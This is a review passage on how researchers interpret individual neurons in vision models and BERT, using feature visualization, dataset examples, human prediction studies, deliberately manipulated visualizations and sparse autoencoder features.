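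#### Blind labeling by activation level

Goh and colleagues extended the method of *Curve Detectors* to study a few neurons more closely. They divided the range from the strongest inhibition to the strongest activation into equal bands and sampled the same number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme bands. A person who could not see the activations then chose categories, guided partly by what the team already suspected about the neuron, and sorted the images into them. This gave an estimate of how likely an image at each activation level is to belong to each category.

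Such a chart shows precision, the share of images at a given activation level that belong to a category, but not recall, the share of images in the category that make the neuron fire. Most images produce activations close to zero. If one in 10,000 of those images shows a certain politician, a sample of a few dozen will probably include none. Yet in total, there may be more pictures of the politician near zero than at the levels where the neuron fires strongly.

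The team used about 650 images to study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to him. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Images of subjects such as rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. produced its most negative values. Only four images in the sample concerned Black or gay rights, so the team searched the web for both topics and tested the top ten results for each. These images generally produced values around three to six standard deviations below zero. The negative values help show what inhibits the neuron, but ReLU changes them to zero before they reach later parts of the network.

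To address the problem of recall, Goh and colleagues also chose categories and then measured the activations. They searched for photographs of well-known people giving speeches at a microphone, removed unclear ones by hand, and compared the neuron's typical response to each person. They warned that search engine images may not be representative.

The most striking result came from what Goh and colleagues called the East Africa neuron, for which they labeled more than 400 images. The images with the highest activations mostly contained flags, country names and other strong national associations. At medium activations, which are much more common, the images were mostly linked by the ethnicity of the people in them. The researchers suggested that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, whereas a person's appearance is weak evidence found in many more photographs. Someone who looked only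 at the top examples would have concluded that the neuron detects national symbols and missed most of what activates it. The neuron's name is approximate, since the word that activates it most strongly is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

#### Faceted feature visualization

One optimized image cannot adequately represent neurons with so many facets, and the diversity term does not control which facets appear. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a way to generate images of a chosen facet, such as faces, text, logos or architecture.

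They first collected images of the chosen theme. They recorded the activations of a lower layer for these images and for generic photographs, and trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's weights w indicate which lower-layer activations are typical of the theme. They then optimized an image x to maximize

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for the image, and f is the rest of the computation up to the chosen neuron. The first term, f(g(x)), is the neuron's own activation, as in ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, the gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much the neuron's activation would change if each lower-layer activation rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by g(x) entry by entry, written ⊙, estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron. Then wᵀ adds up these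 contributions, with positive weight on those typical of the theme.

A simpler objective would add wᵀg(x), which rewards anything typical of the theme, whether or not it affects the neuron. Suppose two lower-layer detectors are equally typical of faces, so w = (1, 1), and both have an activation of 3. The neuron's gradient is 0.5 with respect to the first detector and 0 with respect to the second. The simpler term equals 6, and half of that comes from the second detector, which doesn't affect the neuron. The term that Goh and colleagues used equals 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1.5, all of it from the first. They found that this version produced much better images.

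They also made the same substitution in the diversity term, which then compares contributions to the neuron instead of raw activations, and they reported a dramatic improvement. The change addresses the unrelated details that appeared in the diverse images of 2017.

For neurons that respond to emotions, the face theme produced smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock. But a researcher must choose the themes in advance, so the method cannot reveal a facet that nobody thought to look for. It also uses photographs to steer the optimization. When the objective favors faces, a face in the resulting image is weaker evidence that the neuron responds to them. Dataset examples can show whether real faces activate the neuron too. When the article appeared, OpenAI added optimized images and dataset examples for every neuron in RN50x4 to Microscope, so readers could compare the two.

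Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, later separated facets without choosing themes beforehand. The image side of CLIP ends with several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the picture in parallel. They measured what each neuron in the final layer contributes to the output through each head. In a larger CLIP model, RN50x16, they replaced each neuron's total contribution with its best approximation along a single direction, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they did the same for each neuron-head pair, accuracy did not change. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, and its path through one head responded most to butterfly patterns on clothing. But one of the top images for that pair did not fit, and they concluded that the pairs remain polysemantic.

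## 2020 to 2026: tests by other researchers, and later practice

The Distill authors mostly judged by eye whether their pictures correctly showed what activates a neuron. From 2020 on, researchers at the University of Tübingen and their collaborators measured how much such pictures help other people predict a neuron's response to a new image.

### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested InceptionV1 using the optimization method from the 2017 Distill article. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either all optimized or all dataset examples. Two new ImageNet photographs appeared between the two sets, one from each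 end of the channel's activation range. The participant had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 channels. They answered correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimized images and 92 ± 2% with dataset examples (margins are two standard errors). With no reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples. Borowski and colleagues had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

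Nine of the 45 channels were hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant, and they still did better with dataset examples than with optimized images. So careful selection does not seem to have made the published optimized images much easier to interpret.

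In a second experiment, ten experts did no better than thirteen laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73 ± 4% of the time with a photograph and 64 ± 5% with an optimized image. With the full set of eighteen images, accuracy rose to 91 ± 3% for photographs but only to 72 ± 4% for optimized images.

The test images were also photographs, which arguably favors photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues answered that such explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how networks respond to natural images. They added that if optimized images identify more precisely what a neuron detects, they should help with natural images too.

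The first part of this answer is convincing if the goal is to predict a network's behavior on photographs. The second part is weaker, because a participant can predict correctly without knowing the cause. For example, a participant who mistook the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector would still correctly pick a photograph of a clock.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

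Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues followed up on that paper in 2021 with *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They write in their acknowledgements that comments on the earlier paper from Olah and others led to the study. It assumes that someone who knows what makes a neuron fire should be able to predict what happens when part of the image is hidden.

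They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. A program had compared the possible positions. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more strongly. The study covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, with 50 online participants for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test themselves, with these results from Zimmermann and colleagues:

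| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine dataset examples | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Four optimized images and five dataset examples | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Nine dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. Optimized images no longer did worse than photographs, but they did not do better either, although the causal argument from 2017 implies that they should have. Showing both kinds, as the Distill articles did, had no measurable benefit over showing one.

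These results do not rule out a modest difference. The margins are three to five points, and even the people who designed the task were right at most 73% of the time, so the task may be too hard to show how much good reference images can help. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no reference images, was right about 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

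The researchers acknowledge that fixed-size squares, each hiding about 16% of the image, cannot precisely cover the part that matters. For neuron 4a:6, where the question was "Baseball—or stripes?", a square could easily hide both the ball and its stitching, so either answer would lead to the same choice. Online participants also spent only about eight seconds on each trial with mixed images. For neuron 4a:143, the Distill authors had formed a guess from optimized images and then checked it against photographs. The study is evidence against the claim that optimized images give people a better general sense of causes at a glance, but it did not test that slower procedure.

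### Other networks and weaker activations

Dataset examples have kept their advantage in later versions of the original task. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task online with 260 participants as part of the 2021 study, and accuracy was 84 ± 3% with dataset examples and 65 ± 3% with optimized images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task to nine networks and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Dataset examples helped more than optimized images in every network where they compared the two, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, although that network's optimized images helped more than those of the ordinary version. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

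The test photographs in these experiments came from the extremes of the activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task harder by using slightly less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more strongly than about 99% of ImageNet photographs do, but accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell almost to chance with optimized images. They also tested the 95th and 85th percentiles with dataset examples, and accuracy fell further.

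These measurements confirm the worry that led the group at OpenAI to sample the whole activation range. People learn little from pictures at the top of the range, whether real or optimized, about how a unit responds to more ordinary images. But the reference images in this experiment all came from the top, so the experiment did not test whether examples from the middle of the range would have helped.

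*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the task. The researchers suspected that participants were using the weakly activating reference images to rule out the wrong answer. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% of the time for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches. Both figures were significantly above 50%.

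The scores in the earlier studies therefore overstate how well people understood the units, by an amount that depends on the network. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, by about 27 points compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

Ruling out the wrong answer may also be easier with photographs than with optimized images, which would exaggerate the advantage of dataset examples. This cannot explain the whole advantage, because participants in Borowski and colleagues' single-image condition saw no weakly activating references and still scored about nine points higher with photographs.

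### How optimized images can mislead

An optimized image can also be wrong about a neuron in a way that no amount of careful viewing would reveal. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering InceptionV1. They took a neuron in the last layer that responds to feathers, with activation F, and another that responds to donuts, with activation D. They then added a classifier that outputs E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an optimized image, including the noise from which optimization starts. A new neuron combines the three, in effect as

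A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimized image shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did the same for every neuron in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the optimized images showed the Mona Lisa.

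They achieved a similar effect in ResNet-50 without a classifier. Optimization usually pushes activations far above the range that photographs produce, so they added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds that range. The optimized images for all 512 channels in one layer were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately. Dataset examples would have exposed the deception in these two cases, because the photographs that activate the altered feather neuron still show feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues warn that people can manipulate dataset examples too, citing 2024 work by Nanfack and colleagues.

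#### Ordinary networks

To find out whether something similar happens in an unaltered network, Geirhos and colleagues optimized images for the classes in the last layer of InceptionV1. They then compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, an optimized image of a cat scores 1 if it is as similar to a photograph of a cat as another cat photograph is, and 0 if it is only as similar as a photograph from a different class, such as an airplane.

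The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that optimized images "do not explain how neural networks process natural images".

Some difference is expected because optimized images lack the ordinary backgrounds and lighting of photographs, which early layers respond to. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple features, but argue that the similarity should be high in the middle layers, where the Distill authors had described detectors for parts of objects. The difference in those layers is a serious problem for anyone who uses the optimized image of a class to explain how the network recognizes that class.

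It is less clear what the result implies for hidden neurons, which were the main subject of the Distill articles. The comparison used only neurons in the last layer, whose images must pass through the entire network. It also measured similarity across all of a layer's activations, including many that may have little influence on the class in question.

#### The theoretical limit

Geirhos and colleagues also considered the case where optimization works perfectly, so that a researcher knows a neuron's highest and lowest values and an image that produces each. If the values run from 0 to 1, the researcher can guess 0.5 for every new image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller maximum error. The images also can't guarantee a correct answer to the simpler question of whether a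 new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

The reason is that many different functions have the same highest and lowest points but behave differently everywhere else. The result holds even under stronger assumptions, such as that the function is known to be convex. It goes away only under very restrictive conditions, such as when the function is a straight line with a single input.

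This is a statement about the worst case, so optimized images can still be informative for some networks. Participants predicted InceptionV1's strong activations better than chance, which suggests that it is one of them. The same reasoning applies to dataset examples, because a neuron's activations on any finite set of photographs do not determine its activations on the rest.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They also recommend always combining optimized images with other evidence, including dataset examples, as the Distill authors had advised.

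### How dataset examples can mislead

A neuron's dataset examples depend on which dataset is searched, and the clearest demonstration comes from BERT, a language model from Google. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections separately for the sentences that most activate single neurons in the model's last layer: questions from the website Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

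For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list alone would have suggested a clear, simple description of the neuron. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

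The researchers also tested whether people see patterns in any set of sentences. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for individual neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random mixtures of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported a similar result for image networks in 2013.

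Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences that score highest in any direction come from the edge of that region, where they are likely to be near each other and so share a subject. That shared subject may be due more to their closeness than to what the neuron represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description of a neuron on several datasets before accepting it.

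The experiment does not show how common the problem is in image networks. But InceptionV1's dataset examples came mostly from ImageNet, which is also a limited collection, with its own typical subjects and backgrounds. Optimized images are a useful check because making them does not require searching a collection.

This check is harder for language models because a sentence consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words). A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot change a token slightly.

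### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers have since responded to polysemantic neurons by studying directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction, now usually called a feature, corresponds to a single concept. Olah's later group at Anthropic used this approach in 2024 to extract features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Colin and colleagues, who describe sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons, applied them to six vision transformers in 2026. For most of these networks, the autoencoder had 7,680 features and used 38 at each position in the image.

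Colin and colleagues still used both kinds of picture from the Distill articles to explain a feature. Participants saw one optimized image and nine dataset examples, along with heatmaps that marked where in each photograph the feature fired. The optimized images came from a newer method, MACO. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no generally accepted way to make such images for vision transformers.

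Participants no longer chose between two photographs, so they could not succeed by ruling one out. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on how the heatmap value at that point ranks among all the points in the photograph, scaled so that a point with the average value scores 50 and the strongest point scores 100. In a separate task, they described the feature in their own words.

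The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. A vision transformer conventionally trained on labeled images had a median score of 86 in the clicking task. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and about 80, with CLIP at 79.7. The models whose features fired in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher, but six models are too few to do more than suggest a pattern.

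All participants saw the optimized image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study does not show how much each contributed. Even with all three, people can be confident and wrong. Participants were most confident when describing the features of the model DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions.

Testing every unit in even one network with human judges is expensive, so other work has tried to replace them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated in 2023 that testing every unit in InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. According to Colin and colleagues, an automated measure from 2024 uses a computed similarity between images in place of participants' choices, and its results correlate with the participants' results. By this measure, networks differ mainly in how many very hard-to-interpret units they contain.

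Colin and colleagues also automated part of their scoring, using CLIP to compare each written description with crops from the nine dataset examples that the participant had seen. This method can score thousands of descriptions, but the crops all come from the top of the activation range. A description can therefore score well even if it omits everything that activates the feature more weakly.
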